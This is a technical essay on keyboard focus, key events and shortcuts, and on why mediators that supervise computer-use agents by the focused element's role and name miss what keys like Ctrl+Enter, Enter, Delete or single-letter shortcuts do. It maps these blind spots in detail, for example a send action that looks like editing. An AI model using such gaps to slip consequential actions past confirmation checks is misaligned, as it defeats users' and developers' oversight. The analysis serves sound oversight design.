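# Keyboard focus and shortcuts in the mediation of computer-use agents

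## How a keystroke reaches a program and what an element-based check sees

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates software through its graphical interface, using clicks and keystrokes. The same actions that fill in a form can also send a message, delete a file or pay a bill. A developer may therefore place a program called a mediator between the agent and the computer to allow, change or refuse each action, or hold it for confirmation. Element-based mediation judges whether an action is harmless or consequential by the type, label and state of the element it will touch, such as a button, field or menu item. The label is a fair guide to what clicking a "Delete" button will do, but the element is often a poor guide to the effect of a keystroke.

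A user might tell an agent to draft an email but not send it. The agent opens a mail program in a browser, fills in the recipient and subject, clicks into a text field named "Message body" and writes the message. Keyboard focus, which determines the window and the element within it that receive the next keystroke, is now on that field. The agent then presses Ctrl+Enter, a key combination that sends the message in this mail program.

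An element-based mediator would work from a record like the one in the right-hand column below. The left-hand column shows the record for sending the same email the other way.

| | Clicking the Send button | Pressing Ctrl+Enter |
|---|---|---|
| Role | button | text field |
| Name | Send | Message body |
| State | enabled | enabled, editable, focused |
| Input | left click | Ctrl+Enter |

Even a crude rule such as "refuse clicks on anything named Send" stops the first action. The second looks like editing, because the element's role, name and state are the same as when the agent was typing the greeting. Only the last line of the record has changed, and nothing in the record connects Ctrl+Enter with sending. A mediator could keep a list of suspicious key combinations, but that list would rely on knowledge of the mail program that the element doesn't provide.

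### The accessibility tree, roles and names

The record comes from the accessibility tree, the structured description of an interface that software exposes to screen readers and other assistive technology. Each element has a role (its type) and usually a name (its label). Liu, Zhong and Shi (2026) write in *TACTILE* that an element may also expose a value, states such as enabled, selected or expanded, its place in the hierarchy, its position on the screen and the actions it supports. They contrast this with a screenshot, which can show the word "Send" without showing whether it belongs to a button or whether the button is enabled.

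The tree is useful to agents as well as to their supervisors. TACTILE is a layer of tools that consults the tree first and falls back on recognised text and images. OpenAI's Codex agent completed 50.0% of a set of desktop tasks with it, compared with 41.1% without it, and the gain was larger where the applications exposed good accessibility data. These completion rates are little evidence of how well anyone could supervise the agent, but they help explain why a designer would use the tree. Liu and colleagues also warn that real applications often expose trees that are incomplete, stale or misleading, so even a click can be recorded incorrectly.

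Keys pose a further difficulty that even a perfect tree would not remove. A button's name, such as "Send", generally describes what happens when somebody presses it, while a text field's name, such as "Message body", describes what the field holds. A check that reads both names in the same way looks in the field's name for an effect that its author never described.

*WebArena* (2023) is a benchmark of web tasks in which the agent reads a page as an accessibility tree. One of its sample prompts includes a line that describes the search box of a map site as a textbox named "Search" that has focus and is not required. The example answer is to type a query into that box and press Enter, which submits the search. A reader could guess this result from the name "Search" but not from the role "textbox", and the line would have the same form if pressing Enter only started a new line.

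### Two levels of focus

Keyboard focus works on two levels. One window on the desktop is active, and the operating system sends keystrokes to it. Within that window, one element has focus, and the application normally directs the keystrokes there. To predict where Ctrl+Enter will arrive, a mediator has to identify both the active window and the focused element.

The operating system's focus can differ from the focus inside a web page. *UI Events* (2026), a working draft from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which maintains the standards for web pages, distinguishes the two. Focus can also differ within the browser, because the address bar can have focus while the page does not. When a user switches from the browser to another application, the page's focused element normally stays the same. "Message body" can thus be the focused element of its page while a terminal or a chat program in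 front of it receives every key. A record built from the page alone would then correctly identify the page's focused element but be wrong about where the keystroke went.

### The path of a key event

Suppose the mail window really is active. The agent's request for Ctrl+Enter becomes a key event, which passes through several hands before anything happens.

The operating system can act on a keystroke first. It keeps some combinations for itself and never delivers them to an application as ordinary input. The documentation of agent-desktop, a tool agents use to control desktop programs, gives as Mac examples the combinations that open the force-quit dialog and lock the screen. These work the same way whichever element has focus. The system does not usually reserve Ctrl+Enter, so it passes that combination to the active application, in this case the browser.

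The browser has shortcuts too, such as those for opening tabs and closing windows. It reserves some and lets pages override others. It passes the rest of the keystrokes to the page as `keydown` events, each with a target. W3C's *Keyboard Events* says that keyboard events are "commonly directed at the element that has the focus". An older wording was more exact, naming the focused element or, if there was none, the body of the page, or failing that the root element. Kacmarcik (2015) relayed a complaint from Jeffrey Yasskin that "the body" does not identify a single element, because a browser may hold several browsing contexts at once, each with several documents. This ambiguity is a practical concern for pages that contain frames.

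A key event is aimed at one element, its target, but a script attached to a different element may act on it. The event travels down through the elements that contain the target and then back up through them, and a script attached to any of them can respond. In a browser conformance test on Searchfox, Mozilla's site for searching source code, the page gives focus to a text input and attaches its key handler to the whole document. To pass, a browser must deliver the key events to that handler with the input marked as their target. A companion test in Google's source code expects the body to be the target when nothing has focus.

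In the mail program, the text field itself may have no script for Ctrl+Enter. The handler could be on the composing pane around the field, or on the whole page. It recognises the combination, sends the message and cancels the event, so the field does nothing with it. If no script had cancelled the event, the browser would have carried out its default action. W3C's table of events lists the default action for `keydown` as "Varies", with possibilities that include entering text, moving focus and activating an element.

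An accessibility tree includes an element's parents, so a mediator can see that the field sits inside a composing pane. But the tree describes elements for people who use assistive technology, and it doesn't list the scripts attached to them. Some pages declare their shortcuts in the markup. If a page doesn't, a mediator that looks further up the tree will find more roles and names but not the shortcuts.

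### What a click carries and a keystroke does not

A click includes either a position or a reference to an element. If it includes a position, the mediator can look up the element there and read its role and name. A shortcut such as Ctrl+Enter includes neither, so the mediator must work out the target from the computer's current state, and the result may be wrong if that state changes before the key arrives.

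The difference between clicks and keystrokes is one of degree, because a click's target and effect can also be unclear. Mouse events also travel through parent elements, so a script on a parent can act on them. An agent can hold down a key while clicking, which may change what the click does. Some agent tools allow a click without a position, which lands wherever the pointer is. A drawing canvas or a remote desktop may appear in the tree as a single blank rectangle even though a person sees many controls. Still, when an agent clicks a labelled button on a well-made page, the click usually identifies the target and the label roughly describes the effect, while a keystroke on the same page provides neither piece of information.

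### How agent tools express keys

The software through which an agent acts could make up for some of this by requiring every key action to name an element. Only some of it does, so the information available to a mediator depends on the software.

Anthropic's *Computer use tool* gives its Claude models control of a desktop through separate calls. The click call has a field for a screen coordinate. The typing call has only a text field, and the text goes to "the current keyboard focus". The key call takes a key or combination, with an optional count of up to 100 repetitions. Claude may group several calls into a batch. In the documentation's example, it clicks near the top of the screen, types a search phrase and takes a screenshot. The phrase goes to "whatever the preceding click focused".

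That phrase means that where the text goes depends on earlier events. To work out the destination, a mediator would have to know what the earlier click hit, whether it moved the focus as intended and whether anything has moved it since. The replies are not much help, because the application running the calls may acknowledge each click or keystroke with only "OK". Anthropic advises developers who want human confirmation of consequential actions to check before each call in a batch, since one batch can complete a multi-step action. The email example would fit in one batch that clicks into the message, types the text and presses Ctrl+Enter.

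Anthropic's *Browser use tool* can return a page's accessibility tree with a reference attached to every element. The click call accepts such a reference, but the typing and key calls can specify only a tab, not an element. In one of the documentation's examples, Claude clicks a search box by its reference, types a word and presses Enter, and the browser loads a page of results. The click could be checked directly against an element, but the Enter keypress, which had the largest effect, could not. Amazon Web Services' *BrowserAction* is similar. Its mouse click acts at specified coordinates, while the descriptions of its three keyboard actions mention only keys or text.

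Playwright, Microsoft's library for automating browsers, has a server that exposes its functions to agents and treats text and keys differently. According to Playwright's *Interaction*, a click takes a reference to an element, such as a button named "Submit". The typing action described in *Forms* also requires a target element. It fills in the whole text at once by default, but can type more slowly, one character at a time, for pages whose scripts respond to keys. The key action in *Keyboard & Mouse* takes a key but no element, and the documentation's first example of it is pressing Enter to submit a form. In another copy of the server's documentation, *core automation*, the typing action has an extra field for a readable description of the element, "used to obtain permission to interact with the element". The key action has no such field, so a person asked to approve it would have little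 information beyond the key itself.

BrowserGym, a research framework for web agents, supports both forms. *The BrowserGym Ecosystem for Web Agent Research* (2024) describes a `press` action, which takes an element's identifier and a key combination, focuses that element and then presses the keys, and a `keyboard_press` action, which takes only the key combination. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) reuses this split, giving the action with an element to agents that read the page as text and the action without one to agents that work from screenshots. In the text version, the surrounding program rejects any identifier that is not in the agent's current view of the page. This simple check is not possible when the agent sends only a key combination, because there is no identifier to check.

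| Documentation | What a click specifies | What text entry specifies | What a key press specifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, desktop tool | coordinate, or current pointer position | text only | key only |
| Anthropic, browser tool | element or coordinate | text, optionally a tab | key, optionally a tab |
| Playwright, agent server | element, or coordinate in a separate mode | element, with optional Enter | key only |
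| *The BrowserGym Ecosystem for Web Agent Research*, element actions | element | element | element and key |
| *The BrowserGym Ecosystem for Web Agent Research*, coordinate actions | coordinate | text only | key only |
| *WebArena* | element | element, with Enter by default | key only |
| agent-desktop | element | element | key, sent to the application |

In *WebArena*, the typing action presses Enter after the text unless the agent switches that off. *World-Model-Augmented Web Agents with Action Correction* (2026) keeps this convention, and *ANGLER* (2026), a benchmark that attacks web agents, has a typing action that can append a newline. Playwright makes Enter an option that is off by default. With any of these, a "type" action aimed at a text field may also submit a form. A mediator that inspects the element and the text but skips the final argument will miss the Enter keystroke, which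 the agent does not issue as a separate action.

Naming an element for each key is still an improvement. It shows the mediator which element the agent intended and makes target-bound delivery possible, in which input goes to a named window or element instead of to whatever has focus. But it does not show what the key will do. If the agent in the email example used BrowserGym's `press` with the identifier of "Message body" and the combination Ctrl+Enter, the mediator would receive the same harmless-looking role and name, and the email would be sent.

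A supervised agent will press keys, sometimes because its developer asked it to. Anthropic, for example, suggests prompting the model to use keyboard shortcuts when dropdown menus and scrollbars are hard to operate with the mouse. Developers therefore can't avoid the issue by assuming that agents will mostly click.

The claim to be tested is that a key's effect depends on the focus, the selection, the program's current mode, the user's settings and the key bindings in force (the rules that tie keys to commands), while role and name give only part of the focus. They describe the focused element but not whether its window is active. The claim is weaker for some keys. A letter typed into an enabled text field nearly always adds that letter, so a mediator that assumes this will seldom be wrong. The claim fails for any key whose effect an observer could predict from role and name alone, so the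 keys to test are those that do more than add characters.

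## What keys do that the focused element's role and name do not say

### Enter in a one-line field

Enter is probably the most common key that does more than add characters. In a one-line field on a web page, it usually submits the form. WHATWG, the group of browser makers that maintains the HTML standard, calls this rule "implicit submission" in *Form control infrastructure*. The browser finds the form's default button, which is the first submit button in the page's order that belongs to that form, and clicks it if it is enabled. WHATWG doesn't require browsers to support this, but strongly encourages it because some pages can't be used without it.

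Pressing Enter in a field named "Phone number" can have the same effect as clicking "Place order", so a mediator that reads only the phone field would judge the wrong element. It could instead find the form's default button, which WHATWG defines as the form's first submit button, and treat Enter as a click on it. This would work on many well-built forms, but the default button can be hard to identify from the accessibility tree. The tree gives submit buttons and ordinary buttons the same role, and a button can belong to a form elsewhere on the page. The default button also may not be the prominent one. If a form's code puts "Remove item" ahead of "Save", Enter removes the item. A button that the page hides with styling can still be the default under WHATWG's definition, but it normally doesn't appear in the tree.

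If a form has no submit button, Enter submits it only if it has no more than one field of certain types, including text, search, email, password, number and date. Enter would thus submit a form with a single search box but do nothing in a form with two login fields, unless a script on the page handled the key.

The result can still vary once submission begins. The browser first checks the fields, and if one is invalid, it stops the submission and may move the focus to that field, which then receives the agent's next keystrokes. A script can also cancel the submission. Otherwise the outcome depends on the form's method and destination, which the accessibility tree does not show. Enter may load a page of search results, post data to a server or close a dialog. In a WHATWG example, a user types the same words into two forms with the same fields, and one form puts the words in the address of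 the page it loads while the other sends them in the body of a request.

In a multi-line text field, Enter normally starts a new line. The accessibility tree can mark a field as multi-line, and a mediator that used this information would correctly predict what Enter does on most ordinary web forms, but not in programs that assign the key a different function.

### Ctrl+Enter and similar combinations

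Google lists Ctrl+Enter, the combination from the email example, as the shortcut for sending in Gmail (Command+Enter on a Mac). Microsoft lists Ctrl+Enter for sending in new Outlook, the current version of its mail program, and another Microsoft list of mail shortcuts ties it to the view for composing a message. A mediator that treated Ctrl+Enter as "send" in any mail program would therefore often be right.

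In Gmail, Ctrl+B makes text bold, while Ctrl+Shift+B adds blind-copy recipients, whom the other recipients can't see. Ctrl+Shift+C adds copy recipients, and Ctrl+Shift+F lets the user choose a different sender address. A user who asked for a draft wouldn't mind some bold text but would probably want to know about a hidden recipient.

The same combination can also do different things in programs from the same company. Microsoft's article on new Outlook gives Ctrl+F as the shortcut for forwarding a message, but the company's other list gives it as the shortcut for flagging one. At the top of the new Outlook article, Microsoft advises readers to press Ctrl+F to search the article, which is what the keys do in a browser. Gmail lets users replace its default shortcuts with their own, so even a correct list of the defaults may be wrong for a particular account.

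### A setting that changes Enter

In the chat program Slack, users choose whether Enter sends a message or starts a new line. According to Slack's *Set your Enter key preference*, if Enter sends, Shift+Enter starts a new line. If Enter starts a new line, Ctrl+Enter sends on Windows and Linux, and Command+Enter sends on a Mac. Two colleagues could press Enter partway through a message, with the focus in the same field of the same channel, and one would start a new line while the other posted an unfinished message to everyone in the channel.

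A mediator that assumes the program's default may be wrong about a particular user. In Zulip, another chat program, Enter starts a new line by default and Ctrl+Enter sends, but users can change this setting too. Zulip's *Configure send message keys* explains that it uses this default because multi-line messages are more common there than in most other chat products. A mediator that wrongly assumes Enter starts a new line may let a half-written message go out, while one that wrongly assumes Enter sends will stop the agent at every paragraph break.

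Enter can do different things even within one message. Tasker's *Avoiding Slack Accidentally Sending Messages Mid Code-Block* describes an advanced Slack option that stops Enter from sending the message while the writer is typing in a code block. To predict what Enter will do, a mediator would need to know whether the user has turned this option on and whether the cursor is in a code block.

### Delete and the selection

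The Delete key removes whatever is selected or, in a text field with nothing selected, the character after the cursor. In the mail program Thunderbird, it deletes a "message, folder, attachment or selected search text", according to Mozilla. Retyping a search term takes a few seconds, but a deleted folder may hold years of correspondence.

A modifier key can determine whether the user can recover a message deleted by mistake. According to Microsoft's *Delete a message*, Delete in Outlook moves the selected messages to the Deleted Items folder, while Shift+Delete bypasses that folder and removes them permanently. Thunderbird's Shift+Del also bypasses the trash, and Mozilla marks it "no Undo!"

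In a list, the focus and the selection can differ. If the user has selected forty messages in an email list, the focus is on only one row, but Delete removes all forty. A record of the focused row would give the subject line of one message. To learn what else Delete would remove, the mediator would have to read the selected state of every other row.

Pressing Ctrl+A and then Delete is a common way to clear a text field, and an agent may well do it before typing a new value. But in Microsoft's other list of mail shortcuts, Ctrl+A selects all the text when the user is in a message and archives a message when the user is in the message list. If the focus is on the list, Ctrl+A archives a message, and Delete may then delete whichever message the program selects next. In a file manager, where Ctrl+A usually selects every file in the folder, the same two keystrokes would delete them all.

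The selection also changes what a letter key does. A letter typed into a text field replaces any selected text, so pressing "x" after Ctrl+A in "Message body" erases the whole draft. The field's role, name and focused state are the same as when "x" is only added to the end of a sentence.

### Letters outside a text field

Outside a text field, a letter or symbol may be a command. In Gmail, according to Google's list of shortcuts, "e" archives a conversation, "#" deletes it, "!" reports it as spam, "m" mutes it and "f" forwards it. These commands work only if the user has turned keyboard shortcuts on, so what a key does depends on that setting as well as on the focus.

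The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, W3C's standard for making web pages usable by people with disabilities, cover this risk in success criterion 2.1.4. It applies to shortcuts that consist only of letters, punctuation, numbers or symbols. W3C's *Understanding SC 2.1.4 Character Key Shortcuts (Level A)* requires a page with such shortcuts to do at least one of the following:

- let users turn the shortcut off
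- let users change it to include a key such as Ctrl or Alt
- make it work only while the component it belongs to has focus

The third option would help a mediator most, because it ties the command to the focused element. But a page needs to provide only one of the options, so it can meet the criterion with an off switch and leave its single-letter commands on by default.

W3C defines these shortcuts by the character typed, not the number of keys needed to type it. A question mark counts even though it needs Shift on most US and British keyboards. A mediator that treats everything without Ctrl or Alt as ordinary text would therefore miss "#" as well as "e". The criterion also covers sequences, such as G followed by A. In Gmail, "a" on its own replies to everyone, but after "g" it opens All Mail and after "*" it selects all conversations. The focus could be in the same place each time, so the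 mediator would need to know the preceding key to tell which command to expect.

W3C's explanation of the criterion draws on the experience of people who operate computers by speech. An earlier version of *Understanding Success Criterion 2.1.4* describes someone who has a web mail program open, with the focus outside any text field, when a visitor walks in and says "Hey Kim". The microphone picks this up and the speech software turns it into key presses. The "y" archives the current message, the "k" moves down one conversation and the "m" mutes a message or thread. Google's current list of shortcuts uses "e" for archiving, but the greeting also contains an "e", so it would still trigger all three actions.

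W3C's current version no longer has this example and describes a narrower risk. Most speech software checks that a text field has focus before treating speech as dictation, then inserts the text directly. It simulates a key press only after an explicit command such as "Press X key". The risk remains with programs such as Talon Voice, which ignore focus, and especially with the few that turn dictated words into key presses. It therefore comes mainly from sending text as key presses without checking what has focus. An agent tool that types into whatever has focus works in much the same way, although W3C was writing about people.

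Suppose an agent types a sentence meant for "Message body" while the focus is on an open conversation. Each letter may run a command, and a command can move the focus before the next letter arrives. In the word "for", the "f" starts a forwarded message, and the "or" probably ends up in one of that message's fields. A later screenshot might show a new message with most of the agent's text in it, which looks like a small mistake, without showing that an earlier letter archived a conversation.

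Some stray letters do no damage. Microsoft says that pressing any letter or digit in new Outlook's Folder pane jumps to a folder name. The jump changes no data, though it can change what the next key acts on. W3C exempts such shortcuts from the criterion because they work only while the component has focus.

### Terminals and modal editors

In a terminal, a program called the shell reads each typed line and runs it as a command when it receives Enter. An agent that types `rm -r drafts` on a Mac or Linux machine changes nothing until then, but if the string ends with a newline that the tool sends as Enter, the shell deletes the folder. A mediator that approves typed text as harmless and checks only separate Enter actions would miss this, which is a reason to split typed strings at each newline.

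Newlines in the middle of a string can also trigger actions. A three-line string sent to a shell may run as three commands. In Slack, with Enter set to send, a three-paragraph message may go out as separate posts. In a one-line web field, the first newline may submit the form, and the rest of the text would then go to whatever has focus. These outcomes depend on whether the agent's tool inserts the text all at once or presses Enter for each newline, and the string in the agent's request may be the same in both cases.

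Letters also have two meanings in some text editors, called modal editors, where they add text in one mode and run commands in another. Vim, which people often run in a terminal, starts in normal mode, where letters are commands. If an agent types "Dear Ana," there, the capital "D" deletes the rest of the line, the "e" moves the cursor to the end of a word and the "a" switches to the mode for inserting text. The remaining "r Ana," appears in the document. The result looks like a typing error and doesn't show that a line has lost its ending.

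The accessibility tree may show a mediator very little about what a key will do. Many terminals appear there as one large text area, whether the program inside is a shell, Vim or something waiting for a password. Familiar shortcuts can also work differently in a terminal. Ctrl+C, which copies text in most Windows and Linux applications, usually interrupts the running program there.

### Composing Japanese and Chinese text

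People who write Japanese or Chinese usually type a word by its sound and then choose the characters they want. A program called an input method editor (IME) handles this, and the text remains provisional until the user confirms it. In Microsoft's example, the user types "haru", the Japanese word for spring, and the IME shows it in phonetic characters as はる. The space bar converts it to 春, while Enter keeps the phonetic spelling. Number keys choose from the list of candidates instead of typing digits, and Esc closes the list. Apple's *Keyboard shortcuts for Japanese conversions on Mac* lists Return as the key that confirms a conversion.

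While a user is choosing a word in an input method editor (IME), Enter should only confirm the word, but the application may also act on the key. Mozilla's *IME handling guide* says that an IME handles keys before or after the focused application, depending on the platform. W3C's draft *Technique SCR41* warns that the keys that control an IME, such as Enter, Tab and Escape, also produce `keydown` events on a web page. A script that sends a message on every Enter will therefore send it while the user is still choosing a word. Another W3C draft, *Handling IME composition in web apps*, recommends that the script check the event's `isComposing` property to see whether composition is under way. A script that waits for the form's `submit` event doesn't need this check, because the browser fires that event only after composition has ended.

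Users of several products have reported that Enter sent a message when they pressed it to confirm text in an input method editor (IME). Unity's *Enter key submits prompt when confirming Japanese IME composition* describes the problem on macOS, in the AI assistant inside Unity's game-development software. Unity could not reproduce it on Windows 11, called the behaviour expected, and pointed users to a preference that makes Ctrl+Enter the sending key. In GNOME's *Message entry consumes Enter before IME*, a user of Fractal, a chat program for Linux, reports that Enter sent the message instead of committing the text. *While I’m typing Japanese text with IME (Input Method Editor)*, a thread on Intercom's forum, describes the company's website chat widget, which used to handle Japanese correctly and then began sending unfinished text. Intercom replies in the thread that it has released a fix. These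 individual bug reports can't show how common the problem is, but they do show that the effect of Enter in one field can vary with the operating system and the version of a script.

A page that makes the recommended `isComposing` check may still mistake the Enter that confirms a composition for an ordinary Enter. According to a 2016 bug report for WebKit, Safari's browser engine, Safari could deliver the confirming Enter after composition had ended, with `isComposing` set to false. One commenter was still having trouble in 2023. Another pointed out that accent keys, such as "^" on a French keyboard, also start a composition, so the problem isn't limited to Japanese and Chinese.

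An agent can avoid most of this if its tool inserts finished text directly into the field. The risk arises when the tool simulates individual keys while an IME is active. Even the letters may then come out differently, as "haru" does.

### Combinations that act whatever has focus

Microsoft lists two key combinations that Windows itself handles. The Windows key with the space bar switches between keyboard layouts, and the Windows key with a full stop opens the emoji picker. Switching the layout can change the character that every later key produces, even though the switch looks harmless.

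In browsers on Windows and Linux, Ctrl+W usually closes the current tab, whether the focus is on "Message body" or a blank part of the page. Microsoft lists Ctrl+N for creating a new message or calendar event in new Outlook, but in most browsers the same keys open a new window. A mediator that recognised a mail program and assumed its desktop shortcuts could therefore be wrong when the program was running in a browser.

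Assistive software can also intercept keys. W3C explains that screen readers on Windows have a browse mode in which they intercept every key press and pass only some to the page. If a button has focus, the page receives Space, Enter and a few general keys such as Tab. Screen readers on a Mac normally don't intercept ordinary keys, so the same letter could run a page's shortcut on one computer and a screen reader's command on another.

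### One field and eight inputs

Suppose the mail program in the email example uses Gmail's keyboard shortcuts and runs in a browser on Windows. The focus stays on the "Message body" field throughout.

| Input | What the tree reports | What handles the key | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| e | text field, "Message body", focused | the field | adds the letter, or replaces selected text |
| Enter | text field, "Message body", focused | the field | starts a new line |
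| Enter while composing a Japanese word | text field, "Message body", focused | the IME, and possibly a page script | confirms the word, but a careless script may also act |
| Delete after Ctrl+A | text field, "Message body", focused | the field | erases the whole message |
| Ctrl+Enter | text field, "Message body", focused | a page script | sends the email |
| Shift+Esc | text field, "Message body", focused | a page script | moves focus to the main window |
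| Ctrl+W | text field, "Message body", focused | the browser | closes the tab, perhaps after a warning |
| Windows key+Space | text field, "Message body", focused | the operating system | switches to another keyboard layout |

The second column is the same in every row because it records only role, name and focus. A record that also included the selected text could distinguish the Delete row. Shift+Esc is harmless by itself because it only moves the focus, but if shortcuts are on, pressing "e" straight afterwards can archive a conversation instead of adding a letter to the message.

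### What more element data would reveal

A mediator could read much more from the accessibility tree than a role and a name. It could find the selected rows in a list and often the selected text in a field, which would answer most questions about what Delete would remove. Long lists are an exception, since many programs put only the visible rows in the tree. A marker for multi-line fields would help the mediator tell what Enter would do on ordinary web forms, and it might find the default button in the surrounding form.

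The focused element's role already helps the mediator catch text meant for somewhere else. If the agent asks to type a paragraph while the focus is on a list or a button, the mediator can stop the action without knowing what the letters would do. If a page declares its shortcuts in its markup, the mediator can read those too. In a terminal, the visible text may show how keys will be interpreted, such as the "INSERT" that Vim normally displays at the bottom of the screen while letters add text.

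What a key does also depends on things outside the focused element. The description of a message field doesn't include user settings, such as Slack's Enter preference and Gmail's shortcut switch, or the page scripts that respond to Ctrl+Enter or mishandle an IME composition. The operating system and the browser have their own key bindings, and the IME tracks whether a word is still provisional. In Gmail, pressing "g" or "*" changes what a following "a" does but may leave no trace in the tree, so the mediator would have to remember the previous key.

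## Finding out which element will receive the keys

Before a mediator can predict what a key will do, it has to know where the key will go. It can find out by answering six questions, in this order:

1. Which window is active?
2. Which element in that window has focus?
3. Does that element accept text?
4. What text or items are selected?
5. Is a dialog or pop-up list open?
6. Is an input method editor (IME) composing text?

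The mediator checks the window first because a page can report a focused element while another program receives every key. It reads the selection and any unfinished composition later because it has to know which element to read them from. In the email example, the mail window is active and the focus is on "Message body" just before the agent presses Ctrl+Enter. The field accepts text, nothing is selected, and there is no open dialog or unfinished composition.

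### The calls on each platform

A script inside the browser can get most of this information from the page. A program outside the browser has to use the operating system's accessibility interface, which is UI Automation on Windows, the Accessibility API on macOS and AT-SPI on most Linux desktops.

| | Web page | Windows UI Automation | macOS Accessibility | Linux AT-SPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active window | `document.hasFocus()`, for this page only | `GetForegroundWindow`, an ordinary Windows call | `AXFocusedApplication`, then `AXFocusedWindow` | window with the state `ACTIVE` |
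| Focused element | `document.activeElement` | `GetFocusedElement` | `AXFocusedUIElement` | object with the state `FOCUSED` |
| Accepts text | element type, or `isContentEditable` | `IsReadOnly` | whether `AXValue` can be set | `EDITABLE`, without `READ_ONLY` |
| Selection | `window.getSelection()`, or `selectionStart` and `selectionEnd` in a field | `GetSelection` for text, `GetCurrentSelection` for items | `AXSelectedText`, `AXSelectedRows` | text interface for text, `SELECTED` for items |
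| Open dialog | dialog elements in the page | `IsModal` | `AXModal` | `MODAL` |
| Composition | `compositionstart` and `compositionend` events | `GetActiveComposition`, where the application supports it | no standard attribute | no state for it |

On the web, `document.activeElement` returns the element that receives key events, according to MDN's *Document*, part of a reference site for web developers. MDN recommends `document.hasFocus()` to check whether that element has focus. WHATWG's *User interaction* defines this call to return false when another window or the browser's address bar is receiving the keys. A mediator needs both checks and a third for the selection.

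On Windows, `GetFocusedElement` returns the element that has the input focus, according to Microsoft's *IUIAutomation::GetFocusedElement method (uiautomationclient.h)*. If the mediator then reads the element's role, name and value one at a time, the results may come from different moments. Microsoft's *IUIAutomation::GetFocusedElementBuildCache method (uiautomationclient.h)* describes a variant that fetches the element together with any properties the mediator has requested. A mediator that already holds a reference to "Message body" can instead check whether that element has keyboard focus, using the property described in Microsoft's *IUIAutomationElement::CurrentHasKeyboardFocus Property*.

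On macOS, a mediator can find the focused element through a system-wide object, whichever application is active. TeamDev's *AXUIElement*, which documents a Java version of Apple's interface, recommends the object for this purpose. The mediator has to be a trusted accessibility client, a program that the Mac allows to read and control others. According to Apple (2004), each object in the application checks which of its children has focus and passes the query to that child, until the query reaches an object with no children.

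AT-SPI has long lacked a single call for the focused element. It gives every object a set of states, listed in GTK's *AtspiStateType*, and a client searches for the object marked `FOCUSED` inside the window marked `ACTIVE`. Diggs (2011), in *Create a method so clients can request the currently-focused object*, asked for a direct call. In the same discussion, Samuel Thibault said he had written such a search for brltty, a program for braille displays, and that loops in some applications' trees made it grow out of control. GNOME closed the request in 2021 while clearing out old reports. A mediator can mostly avoid the search by listening for focus events from the start and remembering the latest one.

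An open dialog needs a separate check because a pop-up doesn't always change the active window. GNOME's *org.a11y.atspi.Accessible* describes pop-up windows that appear while the window behind them stays active. In a web page, a modal dialog normally makes everything behind it inert, and under WHATWG's rules the browser doesn't dispatch key events to inert elements. If an agent kept typing into a field behind such a dialog, its text would be lost and it would get no error.

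### Frames and hidden parts of a page

A web page can embed another page in a frame. When the focus is on a text field inside the frame, `document.activeElement` in the outer page returns only the frame. The mediator then has to repeat the call inside the frame, and in any frame nested within it, until the call returns an element that isn't a frame. Browsers stop a page's scripts from doing this when the frame comes from a different site, as a payment company's card form usually does. The mediator would detect that the agent was typing into the payment frame, but not whether the digits were going into the card number or the security code field.

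Shadow roots cause a similar problem. A shadow root is a part of a page that a component keeps separate from the rest. When a field inside it has focus, `document.activeElement` returns the component instead of the field. Kochi, in a discussion of the standard, gives the example of a web app built as a single component, where the property always returns the whole app. If the shadow root is open, a script can read `activeElement` again inside it to find the field. If it is closed, outside scripts can't do this.

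These barriers apply to scripts in the page. The browser's accessibility tree normally includes the contents of frames and closed shadow roots, because people who use screen readers need them. A mediator outside the page can therefore often identify a field that a page script can't. But the operating system may also report a container instead of the focused element inside it. According to Apple's documentation for macOS, if a focused object has no children and accessibility clients are meant to ignore it, it returns its nearest ancestor that they aren't meant to ignore.

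Focus can also cross from one program to another within a single window. Installed web apps on a Mac can run in a different process from the browser that draws their pages. Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, contains code to correct the focused element that macOS reports in this case. Other applications split this way may lack such a correction.

### Lists where the focus stays on the container

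Suppose an agent addressing an email to Ana types "an" into the recipient field, and the mail program suggests Ana and Andrew. The agent presses the down arrow twice, which highlights Andrew. If it then presses Enter, it adds the wrong person. In many web pages, the focus stays in the recipient field throughout, and the page uses an attribute called `aria-activedescendant` to tell assistive technology which suggestion is active (MDN, *aria-activedescendant*). A record of the focused element would therefore show the recipient field and perhaps the letters "an", but not that Andrew is highlighted.

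A mediator should read both the attribute and the script property, because a page may use either to set the active item. According to MDN's *Element*, setting the property clears the attribute, so a check of the attribute alone would find nothing.

The operating system and the page may report different focused elements at the same moment, and both can be correct. A 2011 W3C mailing list exchange involving Bolter distinguished the focus an accessibility interface reports from the focus a user perceives. In the email example, a page script might report the recipient field while the accessibility interface reports Andrew, the active item. The mediator should keep both results, because the field receives the key and the active item helps determine what the key selects.

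Large tables on Linux may need even more care. One state on GTK's list marks containers whose children a client shouldn't read one by one, because the container sends an event whenever a different child becomes active. A mediator that started listening after the last such event would not know which row was active.

### Canvas editors and remote desktops

Some editors draw their text as a picture on a canvas. Google (2021) announced that it was moving Google Docs to this method. A canvas doesn't accept typed text by itself, and Chrome for Developers' *Introducing a new way to build custom web editing experiences* explains that developers have had to put a hidden editable element somewhere on the page to receive it. Some editors built from ordinary page elements also use this technique. Hsieh (2019) named the code editor CodeMirror and Google Docs, before its move to canvas, as examples. egui's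 *eframe 0.34.3*, a framework for building apps that also run in browsers, creates a hidden input field to capture IME and mobile keyboard input.

On such a page, `document.activeElement` may return the hidden field, which is editable and may be empty. The hidden field does have focus, but its contents needn't match the document on the screen. If the user has selected three pages of a report, the hidden field may show no selection, but pressing Delete would still remove the three pages. A newer browser feature, EditContext, lets an editor receive text without a hidden field, though the mediator would still need to get the selection from the editor.

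With a remote desktop, the local computer can report only that the remote-desktop window is active, because everything inside it is an image sent from another machine. A mediator running on that other machine could apply the same six questions there, but one running locally has to rely on the image. A screenshot may show a text cursor in a message field, or may miss it because the cursor is blinking. Recognised text and images only partly make up for missing accessibility data, even for an agent's own purposes. On tasks where that data was missing or unreliable, Liu and colleagues' TACTILE tools raised Codex's completion rate from 27.8% to only 33.3%.

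### Missing and late answers

The calls can fail. On Windows, `GetFocusedElement` returns an error if the element disappears during the call, and Microsoft suggests trying again. In *Why does AXUIElementCopyAttributeValue return kAXErrorCannotComplete*, a post on Apple's developer forum, a programmer could read the role of the Mac's system-wide object but got an error when requesting the focused element or application. Smith (2009) had trouble with similar queries on a Mac and found that they worked after a few seconds' wait. A program could also query the frontmost application, which is how kael, a framework for desktop software, looks up the focused window.

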